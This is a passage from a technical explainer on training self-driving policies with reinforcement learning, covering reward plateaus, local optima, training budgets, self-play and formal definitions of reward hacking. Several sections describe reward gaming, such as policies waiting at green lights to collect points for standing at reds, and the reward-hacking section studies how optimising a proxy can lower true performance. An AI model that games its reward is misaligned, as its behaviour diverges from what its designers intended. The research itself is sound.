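| NAVSIM-v2 | Single path | 25.5 | 29.5 |
| NAVSIM-v2 | 64 paths | 48.3 | 50.1 |

All scores are out of 100. HUGSIM is a closed-loop test in reconstructed real scenes, and its score combines route completion with safety and comfort. The single-path results are a more direct test of copying the teacher, because the other version chooses its path with a network trained to predict a NAVSIM score.

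The gains on HUGSIM were uneven. With 64 paths, the Gigapixel policy scored much higher than the policy trained on human driving on medium scenes (51.9 against 34.6), but lower on easy scenes (67.4 against 73.3) and on extreme ones (21.6 against 32.5), where other vehicles try to cause collisions. Rowe and colleagues found that the policy trained on human driving tended to go fast and sometimes outran those vehicles, while the Gigapixel policy often yielded and got stuck. When the Gigapixel policy collided, its average speed was 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the other policy. The score alone would therefore be a poor basis for judging which policy is safer.

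On NAVSIM-v2, the improvement came from scenes that start with the car out of position. In scenes that start from the original recorded positions, the Gigapixel policies scored lower than their counterparts. DrivoR trained on human driving plus simulated recovery examples had the highest score in the comparison, 54.7.

### Visual shortcuts and new roads

A camera-driven policy can learn to rely on anything in the image that helps it earn reward. If every training road has a dark kerb beside the lane, a policy that steers by the kerb may earn as high a training return as one that steers by the lane markings. The difference will appear only on a road with a different kerb.

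Osiński and colleagues saw this kind of failure with road markings. Policies trained on maps that had only double lines did not respond properly to single ones. In another experiment, they trained one policy with varied weather, graphics quality and image distortions, and a second with much less variation. The second learned faster but did worse in a town and weather that neither had trained on.

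They also tested ten types of policy in a real car, in more than 400 drives over nine routes. The type trained with less visual variation did worst. Among the policies that drove reasonably well, simulator scores predicted performance on the road poorly. Moving vehicles and pedestrians, which were absent from training, may partly explain this.

A policy trained in one town can sometimes handle a new one. Toromanoff and colleagues trained one policy in a single CARLA town with American traffic lights and another in three towns, one of which had European lights. In an unseen American-style town, the two policies did about equally well. In an unseen European-style town, the policy trained in one town did very poorly. The unfamiliar traffic lights are a likely reason, though the towns may have differed in other ways.

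Jaritz and colleagues' rally policy could also follow tracks it had not trained on. It had trained in several locations and seasons, with different road layouts and levels of grip, so fewer visual shortcuts would have worked on all of its training tracks. Testing saved checkpoints on held-out roads and plotting their return beside the training curve can show when a policy starts to depend on such shortcuts.

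## Why reward curves flatten

A plateau is a stretch of training in which average return stops rising. The policy may already be earning nearly all the available reward, or something may be preventing it from earning more, and the curve looks the same either way. To tell these causes apart, engineers have to measure something besides return, or go back to a saved checkpoint, change one setting and see whether learning resumes.

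### Little reward left to earn

A reward curve may flatten because the return is close to its maximum. A car can earn at most one point per step under the Roach reward and 100 points per route under CaRL's, so a designer can check how far below that limit the curve has flattened. The limit may be out of reach, for example when something blocks a route, so a better comparison is the return of a person or a hand-written planner on the same routes. If the policy matches that return, more training on the same reward may change little, even if the driving is still poor.

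The height of a plateau also depends on how hard the task is. In *Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Folkers, Rick and Büskens (2019) used PPO to train policies to reach a target position in a car park. Average reward levelled off considerably lower when training included other vehicles as obstacles. But policies trained with and without other vehicles had similar success rates when tested on 10,000 random tasks with obstacles. Many of the failures began with the car already moving towards an obstacle it couldn't avoid, so no policy could have earned the full return on those tasks.

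The policy's view also limits its score, for example when a lorry hides a van. Jaeger and colleagues suspected that some of their early policies were close to the best score possible with an overhead view reaching only 30 metres ahead. Widening the view at first lowered the driving score from 41 to 31, and it helped only with much more training.

### The stationary car

A local optimum is a behaviour that no small change improves, although a very different one would earn more. In driving, the most common one is staying parked. Suppose a moving car earns c points per step and crashes with probability h at each step. A crash costs K points and ends the episode, and a parked car earns nothing. The expected discounted return of moving is then

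$$V = c - hK + \gamma(1-h)V \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{c - hK}{1 - \gamma(1-h)}$$

The denominator is always positive, so moving has a negative expected return whenever h is greater than c/K. This threshold is Knox and colleagues' indifference point, applied here to a new policy. With one point per step and a 50-point crash penalty, the break-even rate is one crash every 50 steps, or five seconds. A new policy that crashes every three seconds loses two-thirds of a point per step on average, so it does better by staying parked. With more training on the road it might crash only every ten seconds and gain half a point per step, but staying parked keeps it from getting the driving experience it needs to improve.

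CaRL's crash penalty is much milder. At 6 m/s the car earns 0.06 points per step and loses 1 point per crash, so driving earns a net positive reward if the car goes more than 1.7 seconds between crashes.

Shaping terms can cause the same problem without any crashes. For example, a policy training on the Roach reward might not be able to steer yet. Its car is parked on the centre line of a clear, straight road. As soon as the car moves, it veers off at 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) until it is 3.5 metres from the line and the episode ends.

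| Speed | Steps in the episode | Undiscounted return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 900 | −1 |
| 1 m/s | 351 | −285 |
| 3 m/s | 117 | −57 |
| 6 m/s | 58 | 0.5 |

A little throttle earns far less reward than none, because the slow car spends a long time away from the centre line and earns little for its speed. Until the policy can steer, even driving at full speed earns barely more than staying parked. A policy that could steer would earn 900 points in the same 900 steps. Discounting at 0.99 changes the returns but not their order.

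*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes cars that froze in this way. The policies received simulator state instead of camera images, and some learned from collision penalties to stay on the road without heading for the goal. The paper recommends giving enough positive reward early in training to balance the penalties. Another option is to remove a crashed car without penalizing it. The car then loses its chance of reaching the goal, but a failed attempt scores no worse than standing still.

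Engineers can test for a local optimum by keeping the reward the same and starting training from a policy that already drives, such as one trained to imitate human drivers. If this run levels off at a higher return, the original run was probably stuck.

### Waiting at green lights

The habit of waiting at green lights comes from the Roach reward, which gives a car points for standing at red ones. Waiting earns many points in CARLA because its traffic lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Jaeger and colleagues, whose policies all had a privileged overhead view, show one policy that was already waiting at a green light after about 2 million training steps.

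A rough calculation with invented timings shows why this suits a beginner. Suppose the light will stay green for two more seconds and then be red for 40. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that waits earns nothing for 20 steps and then one point per step for 400 steps, which is worth about 80 points. A car that drives on earns one point per step until it crashes, when it loses 7 points if it is moving at 6 m/s. By the formula above, driving on is worth about 47 points if the car crashes every 10 seconds on average, and about 90 if it crashes every 100 seconds. The two choices are worth the same if it crashes about every 44 seconds.

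The trap should therefore weaken as the policy learns to drive. In many of Jaeger and colleagues' seeds, the policy eventually stopped waiting at green lights, but the habit didn't disappear completely. In one fully trained policy, the car approached a green light at 4 m/s, slowed to 3 m/s near it, and sped up to 5 m/s once past. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it slowed down to improve its chance of catching the next red. The reward formula still favours this, since driving at 3 m/s instead of 4 reduces the reward by only a sixth of a point per step.

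### Mini-batches of 256 and 1,024 samples

Jaeger and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of a driving policy stuck in a local optimum by comparing the Roach reward with their own at two mini-batch sizes. The table shows the driving scores given earlier, along with their standard deviation across seeds and an interval for each change.

| Reward | Mini-batches of 256 | Mini-batches of 1,024 | 95% interval for the change |
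|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 | −41 to −23 |
| CaRL's simple reward | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 | 4 to 30 |

Both changes are too large to be explained by the choice of seeds. With the Roach reward and the larger mini-batches, the policy got stuck not driving on many routes, which gave it good rewards for position and heading but poor ones for speed. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but hadn't learned to steer, which is about the worst combination in the speed table above.

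Larger mini-batches might leave a policy stuck in a shallow local optimum because they make updates less noisy. Averaging four times as many samples halves the random error in each update, and that error can sometimes knock a policy out of such an optimum. Jaeger and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, and their experiment doesn't isolate it. They enlarged the mini-batches by collecting four times as many simulator steps per round while keeping the number of updates per round the same. If all the runs had the 10 million steps of their other small experiments, those with larger mini-batches made only about 39,000 updates instead of 156,000, so some of the policies that seemed stuck may just have needed more updates. The smaller number of updates can't be the whole explanation, however, because the simple reward did better under the same change.

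Research on simulated robots suggests that mini-batch size and the amount of data per round should be tested separately. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier group's experiments on difficult robotics tasks. They kept the large number of parallel simulators but cut the mini-batch size from 98,304 to 16,384, and the results improved considerably. They recommend using extra data to make more mini-batches, not bigger ones. For the Roach reward, that would mean collecting 4,096 steps per round and splitting them into 16 mini-batches of 256, which would keep the total number of updates the same as in the original run. If the policy learned to drive, the extra data per round could not have been what trapped it.

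### Exploration that has died out

PPO learns from the actions it samples. Suppose a parked car receives no reward until the policy has pressed the throttle for ten steps in a row. If the policy presses it half the time, about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If the policy presses it a tenth of the time, one attempt in ten billion succeeds, and training will probably end before the first success.

Engineers can watch for a lack of exploration by plotting the spread of the policy's actions beside its return. If the spread has shrunk to almost nothing, they can reload a checkpoint, widen the spread again and continue training. The return should drop at first, because the car drives more erratically. If the return then climbs past the old plateau, lack of exploration was the cause.

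In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on a robot arm. They trained PPO to move the arm's end to a target, then locked one joint so the policy had to find new movements. With the random variation reset to its starting level, the policy solved the new task in simulation within 100 rounds of training. Policies with an ordinary entropy bonus, or none, did much worse. On a real arm with 50 targets, the policy with the reset averaged a score of 0.045, against about −0.01 for the others, but this test used only one seed per method.

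### Steps that are too small or too large

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the network's weights. Many schedules reduce it during training, and Jaeger and colleagues lowered theirs linearly. If a linear schedule ends at zero, the learning rates in the last tenth of training add up to only 1% of the total for the run. The curve may then flatten because the policy can hardly change. To check, engineers can reload a checkpoint from before the end and continue training at a constant rate.

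A curve can also flatten because the policy changes too much. Beukman and colleagues compare PPO to looking for the lowest point of a bowl when every measurement of the slope contains a random error. Their example minimises x·x in 50 dimensions. For a step size η and the amount of noise they used, the average squared distance from the lowest point settles at

$$\frac{9\eta}{4(1-\eta)}$$

This is 0.25 for a step size of 0.1, and about 0.023 for a step size of 0.01. With large steps, the search keeps jumping around the lowest point. With small steps, it ends closer to that point but takes longer.

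Beukman and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained PPO to control simulated robots with 512 different body shapes, using simulator state as input. When they only loosely limited how much the policy could change in each round, the success rate flattened early while the policy kept changing a lot. When they reloaded a checkpoint from the plateau and tightened the limit, learning resumed at once, and the success rate eventually matched that of runs that had used the tighter limit throughout. Loosening the limit on a good policy lowered its success rate to the earlier plateau. Tuning the network's learning rate didn't make up for a limit that was too loose.

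When the return stays flat, measuring how much the policy changes between rounds helps to separate two possible causes. If the policy barely changes, the learning rate may have decayed too far. If it changes a lot, the updates are probably too large for the amount of data behind them, and engineers can tighten the clipping, go over each batch fewer times or collect more data per round.

A driving result from Jaeger and colleagues fits this account. With its original settings, Roach makes 960 updates from each batch of data, compared with 16 under the Atari settings, but its learning rate is 25 times lower. When they gave Roach the Atari learning rate and schedule and kept its other settings, its driving score fell from 22 ± 14 to 2 ± 1. This isn't proof, because they didn't try reloading a checkpoint with smaller steps. In addition, Beukman and colleagues studied only tasks with frequent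 rewards, where exploration is easier than for a car that earns nothing until it moves.

### A network that can no longer learn

Neural networks can gradually lose the ability to learn from new data, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Reinforcement learning may be especially prone to this because an improving policy keeps encountering new situations. For example, a car that has just learned to steer starts reaching junctions.

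Two common warning signs are a growing share of dormant neurons, which produce almost no output whatever the input, and a shrinking gradient, the signal used to adjust each weight. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports both late in the training of large, fully connected networks. Networks with many of their connections removed largely avoided the problem. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a standard PPO policy learned to hold a drone steady in wind, but its performance collapsed after 10 million steps.

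Fixes that work for one algorithm don't always work for another. According to *PRIME* (2026), a paper on drone communication networks, Juliani and Ash found that PPO was just as prone to the problem as other methods, and that several fixes designed for those methods didn't work with PPO.

Counting dormant neurons can also fail to detect that a network has lost plasticity, its ability to learn. *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) shows this for a network that has shortcut connections between its layers and uses layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer. Resetting the neurons that looked inactive didn't restore that network's plasticity. CaRL's network also uses layer normalisation, so it might have lost plasticity even if few of its neurons are dormant. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that the normalisation raised route completion by preserving plasticity, but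 they didn't test this.

A more direct test is to train the plateaued network and a randomly initialized copy on the same new task, such as predicting returns from recorded drives. If the copy learns the task much better, the plateaued network has lost plasticity.

Grieco and colleagues argue that in PPO some apparent loss of plasticity is really a loss of exploration. They studied policies that sample actions from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. When σ is small, a slight shift in the mean action greatly changes the probability of the sampled actions. The gradient grows roughly as 1/σ and the curvature of the training objective as 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradient becomes about 10 times larger and the curvature about 100 times larger, so a learning rate that worked earlier in training may become far too high.

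Grieco and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot whose ground became more or less slippery every 2 million steps. Standard PPO collapsed after about 4 million steps. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to σ² prevented the collapse, but the return stagnated slightly above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000. They then gave standard PPO the same values of σ over time as one of those better methods, and its returns were comparable to that method's. On this benchmark at least, the usual remedies seem to work mostly by keeping exploration going. The mathematics may not apply directly to Roach or CaRL, which draw their actions from a different distribution.

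A reward curve can flatten whether gradients are large or small. Shrinking gradients suggest that the network is no longer learning from its errors. Large gradients on a flat curve suggest that the steps are too large or that the actions vary very little.

### Changes hidden by a flat curve

A policy's driving can change a lot while its average return stays flat. Under the Roach reward, for example, it could spend less time driving on a clear road and more time stopped at red lights, and lose almost no reward.

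Evidence from video games suggests that such changes can be fast. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied methods that choose the action with the highest predicted return. On Atari games, the preferred action changed in a large share of situations within a handful of updates. Some of these changes may have been between actions of nearly equal value, with little effect on the game. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy, so its behaviour may change more slowly, and it can't change at all if the learning rate has fallen to zero.

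Sometimes a plateau hides steady improvement, as in Wang, Chan and Li's lane-changing experiment. Drops in the curve can also have little to do with driving skill. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Jia and Weng (2018) trained a policy on 29 sensor readings from TORCS, a racing simulator. Speed and reward per step levelled off after about 100 episodes, with occasional sharp drops. These happened when the car left the track and got stuck but the simulator failed to end the episode, which could then run for up to 60,000 steps. The learner trained on its latest 100,000 steps, so one such episode could fill more than half of its data with a stationary car.

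Average reward can also stay flat because gains on some routes cancel losses on others. The same weights control the car everywhere, so an update that improves driving on one kind of road can worsen it on another. For example, if half the test routes are in town and half are on motorways, an update that makes the car drive more assertively at junctions may raise the reward in town but lower it on motorways, where the car now follows too closely.

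| Checkpoint | Town return | Motorway return | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the plateau | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| End of the plateau | 75 | 65 | 70 |

Engineers can check whether a policy is still changing after its reward curve flattens by running several checkpoints from the plateau on the same fixed routes, with exploration off, and comparing their returns on each route. Testing each checkpoint more than once shows how much the returns vary by chance. If returns on individual routes differ between checkpoints by more than that, the policy is still changing, and which checkpoint is better depends on where people will use it.

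## How the training budget changes what is learned

The training budget is the amount of training a policy gets, and it varies by a factor of 100,000 across published driving systems. Engineers often respond to a flat reward curve by training for longer. Some policies trained on very large budgets have learned manoeuvres they couldn't do at all earlier in training. But a larger budget costs more, and it doesn't make up for anything the reward leaves out.

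### Steps, kilometres and processor hours

Most papers give the budget in steps. A step is usually one decision by the policy, but designers choose how long it lasts. CaRL made ten decisions a second in CARLA, so a billion of its steps would be about 3.2 years of driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used steps of 0.3 seconds in its simulator, Gigaflow, so a billion steps is about 9.5 years. The simulator may also take more than one step per decision. When Jaeger and colleagues reproduced Think2Drive, each decision lasted for two simulator steps, so the first phase of training was 400,000 decisions but 800,000 simulator steps.

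Self-play makes training steps harder to count, because the learner uses the experience of every vehicle in the scene. One simulator step with 150 vehicles gives 150 agent steps. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* describes scenes in which one policy controls up to 64 vehicles. Jaeger and colleagues doubt that agent steps are as useful as steps from separate simulators, since many views of the same traffic jam may differ little from one another.

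Distance doesn't rise in proportion to steps either. Gigaflow's vehicles covered 3 million km in their first 10 billion steps, 90 million km in the first 100 billion and 1.6 billion km in the full trillion. Those figures imply average speeds of about 1, 3 and 5.3 m/s. The vehicles covered more distance per step as the policy learned to drive, so a budget in kilometres gives little weight to early training.

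The GPU-hours needed to simulate a given number of steps depend heavily on the software. CaRL's longest CARLA run took a week on eight GPUs, or about 1,340 GPU-hours. Gigaflow used 1,900 GPU-hours on the same type of GPU and simulated 3,300 times as many steps. CARLA is a slow simulator, and its software crashes roughly doubled CaRL's training time. CaRL's GPUs were also partly idle because the simulation ran on CPUs.

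### Camera budgets and privileged budgets

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with PufferDrive, a fast simulator that represents the world as simple objects. They trained two policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and reported the training budgets in years of driving. The table converts those years to steps, at ten steps per second.

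| System | Input | Steps | Vehicles that supply steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's first baseline | Camera | 10 million | One per simulator |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | Camera | 50 million | One per simulator |
| Gigapixel, student | Camera | 150 million | All |
| Roach, as retrained for CaRL's tests | Privileged | 10 million | One per simulator |
| CaRL in CARLA | Privileged | 300 million | One per simulator |
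| CaRL in nuPlan | Privileged | 500 million to 1 billion | One per simulator |
| Tartu, Transformer network | Privileged | 18 billion | All |
| Gigapixel, teacher | Privileged | 25 billion | All |
| Tartu, Deep Sets network | Privileged | 200 billion | All |
| Gigaflow | Privileged | 1 trillion | All |

Gigapixel's student learned by copying its teacher rather than from reward, so the largest budget in the table for learning from reward with a camera is 50 million steps. Gigaflow's budget is 20,000 times larger. *Pictura (2026)* explains that self-play on this scale needs a simulator that can run billions of steps, and that every vehicle in such simulators has therefore used privileged input.

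The gap is smaller in GPU time. Raw2Drive, which drives from camera images, took 64 GPU-days, or about 1,540 GPU-hours, slightly more than CaRL's CARLA run. Training from camera images gets far fewer steps from the same hardware because the software has to render the images and the policy needs a larger network to interpret them.

Jaeger and colleagues estimate that a billion steps would be practical at about 1,000 steps per second, a speed researchers have reached with camera images in simulators for indoor navigation. At that speed, a billion steps would take 12 days, but a trillion would take 32 years. Most of the evidence about very long training therefore comes from policies that never had to recognise a car or a traffic light in images, and it may not apply to policies that do.

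### CaRL from 10 million to 300 million steps

Jaeger and colleagues increased CaRL's training in CARLA from 10 million to 300 million steps. The driving score rose from 31 ± 7 to 64 ± 2, and route completion rose from 63 ± 8% to 82 ± 1%. The policy had privileged input throughout.

The mini-batch also grew, from 1,024 samples to 16,384, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra data alone. With the same number of passes over each batch, 30 times as much data in mini-batches 16 times as large gives PPO only 1.9 times as many updates, so the longer run mainly used more data per update.

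A run of 300 million steps with mini-batches of 1,024 would help to separate the two effects, but Jaeger and colleagues didn't report one. Their small experiments took about 19 hours per 10 million steps on one graphics processor, so 300 million steps would take over three weeks. Large mini-batches made the team's long run practical by letting many simulators collect data at once.

Increasing the budget also reversed the effect of CaRL's wider overhead view, which had at first lowered the driving score. The new view marked the planned route only at junctions, so the policy could choose its own lane elsewhere. After 10 million steps, the policy often took wrong turns, which cut route completion from 94% to 63%, although collisions with vehicles became about a third less frequent. A designer who couldn't train for longer would probably have gone back to the old view.

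After 300 million steps, the collision rate had fallen by a further 60%, and the driving score was well above any achieved with the old image. Jaeger and colleagues think the wider view is important for getting past a score of 50, though they report no long run with the narrower one. The policy still missed motorway exits and completed fewer routes than in the short run with the old image.

### A trillion steps of self-play

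Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on variations of eight CARLA maps. Every road user has a destination somewhere on the map and sometimes a few waypoints on the way. The reward has these parts:

- reward for reaching waypoints and the destination;
- small amounts for staying aligned with the lane, keeping near its centre and moving faster than 2.5 m/s;
- penalties for collisions, with an extra amount that grows with speed, and for leaving the road;
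- penalties for crossing a stop line on red, for harsh acceleration or jerk, and for reversing;
- a very small charge for each step spent moving.

The software draws most of the reward weights at random for each vehicle and gives the policy its own vehicle's weights as input, so one network learns many driving styles. Some vehicles are cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. Because the policy can't see other vehicles' weights, a careful driver has to learn to cope with all of these styles.

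Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the finished policy in its own simulator and found that it travelled over 3 million km on average between incidents, counting any collision or departure from the road. For comparison, they cite about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for drivers in the United States. But the test conditions favoured the policy, because every vehicle ran the same policy with cautious settings and the researchers had removed the random disturbances used in training. The human figure comes from real traffic and leaves out unreported minor bumps. The result is strong evidence that the policy can drive for a very long time among careful copies of itself, but it doesn't measure how often the policy would crash on public roads.

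It is hard to judge how much Gigaflow gained from all those steps. On nuPlan's test with reactive traffic, it scored 93.8. The version of CaRL with a reward adapted to nuPlan's score reached 93.1 with a billion steps, a thousandth as many as Gigaflow, and Jaeger and colleagues call Gigaflow's method remarkably inefficient for that reason. But CaRL had trained on nuPlan's own recordings. Gigaflow had never used them, and the same policy also did well in CARLA and on recorded traffic from Waymo. Gigaflow also used some of its training to learn driving styles that nuPlan doesn't test.

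### The order in which skills appeared

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested checkpoints of the Gigaflow policy in a scenario where an obstruction forces several motorway lanes to merge into one. Each checkpoint drove all the vehicles in 100 trials. The times in the table are based on the training run's average speed of 4.4 billion steps per hour.

| Steps | Time into training | Behaviour at the bottleneck |
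|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.4 minutes | Vehicles leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | 14 minutes | They drive forward, avoid collisions and sometimes change lanes, but only those on the right get through |
| 5 billion | 1.1 hours | Merging appears, but vehicles from the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10 billion | 2.3 hours | Vehicles from the left sometimes merge |
| 100 billion | 23 hours | All of them get through reliably |

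In a second test, road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge into one, with no traffic lights. Earlier checkpoints managed only the right turn. Later ones learned left turns across traffic and U-turns, and all the vehicles succeeded reliably after a trillion steps.

Based on these checkpoints, the policy learned basic control first and took at least ten times as long to learn to negotiate with other drivers. The checkpoints are too far apart to show whether it learned to stay in its lane before it learned to avoid collisions, because both skills appeared between 100 million and 1 billion steps.

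The order also depends on the reward, as the early habit of waiting at green lights under the Roach reward showed.

A checkpoint from a longer run can also make a short budget look worse than it is. Gigaflow's learning rate falls along a cosine curve that ends with the run, so after 100 billion steps it was still at 98% of its starting value. A run planned to stop there would have lowered its learning rate by then and might have produced a steadier driver.

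Self-play changes the training conditions over time because the other vehicles improve along with the policy. *TerraZero (2026)* describes this as an automatic curriculum that produces harder interactions without anyone designing them. Self-play also makes the training reward curve harder to interpret. As the other vehicles improve, a policy's average return may stay level even though the policy is getting better, or rise only because the others have stopped crashing into it.

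### Skills and rules without a reward

Gigaflow's reward has no term for merging, overtaking or rerouting, but its vehicles learned to take turns where lanes merge, to pass a car that had stopped unexpectedly, and to turn round or circle the block when something obstructed their route. These behaviours all help a vehicle reach its destination and avoid collisions, and the reward covers both.

The policies trained on the Tartu map show the limits of this effect. Sisask and colleagues started the Transformer policy in the wrong lane for its next turn in 128 tests, and it changed lanes in time in 127. They also used no specific reward for giving way to pedestrians. When a pedestrian was crossing, the vehicle stopped in 14% of tests, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut across in front in 15%. When a pedestrian was waiting at the kerb, the vehicle stopped in 39%.

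The policy seems to have ignored the lines that tell drivers on side roads to give way. In 63 tests where two vehicles would otherwise have collided, there were no collisions, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59% of the tests. Hiding the lines from the policy changed the outcome of only one test. The reward penalised collisions but not failures to respect priority, and the policy had learned to avoid collisions without learning who had priority.

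More training alone is unlikely to teach a vehicle to stop at a stop sign when no one else is there. Under this reward, stopping loses time and gains nothing, so better optimisation should make stopping even less likely. Sisask and colleagues suggest training larger networks for longer, but also adding rewards or human examples for the rules that weren't learned.

Their two policies also show that more experience doesn't always mean better driving. Each trained for eight to ten days on one graphics processor. The Deep Sets network runs faster, so it collected 630 years of driving, eleven times the Transformer's 57. On one set of CARLA routes, the Transformer completed 84% of the distance and the Deep Sets network 56%, and the Transformer had far fewer collisions with vehicles. Their driving scores were almost the same, at 29 and 30, partly because the Transformer had more red-light violations.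 The extra experience didn't make up for the weaker network, but because the networks differed as well as the amount of experience, the comparison doesn't show what more training would do for either one.

Rowe and colleagues do report steady gains from longer self-play training with a single design, but for a student that copies a teacher.

### A hazard met once in 10,000 episodes

Suppose a policy trains on one-kilometre CARLA routes, which take about 1,670 steps at 6 m/s. One episode in ten includes a car that brakes suddenly, and one in 10,000 includes a lorry that sheds its load. The table shows how often the policy would meet each hazard if it completed every route.

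| Steps | Episodes | Sudden braking | Shed load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 6,000 | 600 | 0.6 |
| 300 million | 180,000 | 18,000 | 18 |
| 1 trillion | 600 million | 60 million | 60,000 |

The chance of never meeting the rare hazard in n episodes is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n \approx e^{-n/10{,}000}$$

In the 10-million-step run, the policy has a 55% chance of never encountering a shed load. It would need about 30,000 episodes, or 50 million steps, to have a 95% chance of encountering one.

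One encounter isn't enough to learn from, because PPO has to try a good response before it can make that response more likely. If the policy happens to respond well in one encounter out of 20, even the 300-million-step run has a 40% chance of including no success. The encounters are also far apart, with about 255 rounds of training between one shed load and the next at CaRL's batch size of 65,536 steps. Those rounds would include about 3,000 updates to the network for other situations, and any of them could undo what it had learned.

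Average return barely drops when a policy fails only in rare situations. Under CaRL's reward, a crash halfway along the route loses about 50 points. If one route in 10,000 has a shed load, a policy that crashes at every shed load averages only about 0.005 points less per route than one that handles them all.

Designers can make rare hazards more common in training by staging them, as Jaeger and colleagues did on their CARLA routes. Staging the shed load in one episode in ten instead of one in 10,000 would give 1,000 times as many encounters, but the policy might then drive too cautiously behind ordinary lorries. Gigaflow occasionally blinds up to 5% of its drivers to other vehicles and makes up to 10% brake sharply at random moments.

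Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also kept ordinary driving from taking up most of the updates. On a quiet road the critic predicts the return accurately, so the advantage is close to zero and the policy learns almost nothing. Their software discards every step whose advantage is below 1% of a running maximum, which removes about 80% of the data and more than doubles the training speed. In test runs on about a third of the full budget, policies trained without this filter levelled off at a much lower score on one CARLA benchmark. The filter gives more weight to the few hazards the policy encounters, though it can't help with hazards that never occur.

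Rare simulator faults also begin to matter. Once Gigaflow's policies had almost stopped leaving the road, most of the remaining cases involved thin gaps in the map's road surface, some less than a millimetre wide. The team watched recordings of incidents to distinguish bad driving from coding errors, and retrained after each round of fixes.

### Rewards tuned on short runs

All eight groups who described their process to Knox and colleagues had designed their rewards by trial and error. Long training runs take a lot of compute, so designers who work this way will usually compare rewards on short ones.

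Short training runs favour rewards that a policy can learn from quickly. Frequent guidance, such as Roach's desired speed, helps early in training, but any harm it does may appear only once the policy drives well enough to exploit it. The algorithm's settings also matter, since whether Roach's reward or CaRL's did better depended on the mini-batch size.

Scores also depend on luck. If a designer tried ten equally good rewards once each, and the scores varied as much as they did between Roach's seeds, the highest score would on average be more than 20 points above the true average.

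In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this practice in a small grid world with food and water, not in driving. In computational experiments, they found that a reward can overfit to the learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works well with one set-up but poorly with another. They then observed experienced practitioners designing rewards for the task and again found evidence of overfitting.

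The practitioners also tended to judge each action in each situation separately. But a learning algorithm maximises the sum of the scores over the whole episode, and scores that look sensible individually can add up to a bad incentive, as with Roach's points for standing still at red lights.

A designer can check for overfitting by taking the best few rewards from the short runs and training new policies on each, with several seeds, a larger budget and a second algorithm. The policies are then compared on the same measure of driving. If the ranking of the rewards changes, the short runs were a poor basis for choosing one. If it holds, the choice is safer, though driving can still get worse under a fixed reward as training continues.

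## When higher reward means worse driving

As a policy gets better at earning reward, it also gets better at exploiting any gap between the reward and what people want. Exploiting this gap is usually called reward hacking. Researchers used the term informally for years, and their formal definitions don't always agree on which cases count.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

Both definitions below compare the proxy (the reward used in training) with a true reward that would score driving exactly as people want. Nobody has such a reward for real driving, so in experiments researchers choose a formula to stand in for it and hide it from the learner.

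In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, called two rewards hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. If J₁ is the expected return under the proxy and J₂ the expected return under the true reward, this means that some policies π and π′ satisfy

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The definition covers every possible policy because nobody can predict which ones training will pass through.

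Almost no proxy passes this test. Suppose the best possible policy earns 100 points under both rewards and the worst earns 0. A third policy earns 70 under the proxy but only 50 under the true reward. A fourth policy drives like the best one on 60% of its trips and like the worst one on the rest, so it earns 60 under both. The proxy ranks the third policy above the fourth, and the true reward ranks it below. For any policy whose two scores differ, a mixture that scores between them produces the same reversal. The only safe proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, or that give every policy the same score.

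It is easier to find a proxy that never reverses the true ranking of policies if the policies come from a short, fixed list. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking, but one that gives a point only for the attic ranks cleaning it above cleaning both other rooms. Leaving things out is safe here only if together they matter no more than any single thing the proxy includes. A driving reward that omits comfort, courtesy and right of way would be unlikely to meet that standard.

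Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reward qualifies as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur when the base policy drives:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R} - \tilde{J}_{\text{base}}}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} \cdot \frac{R - J_{\text{base}}}{\sigma_R}\right] > 0$$

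R̃ and R are the proxy and true rewards at a single moment, J̃ and J are their averages under the base policy, and each σ is a standard deviation. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

Two invented policies show how the definitions differ.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70 | 80 |
| Fast | 90 | 60 |

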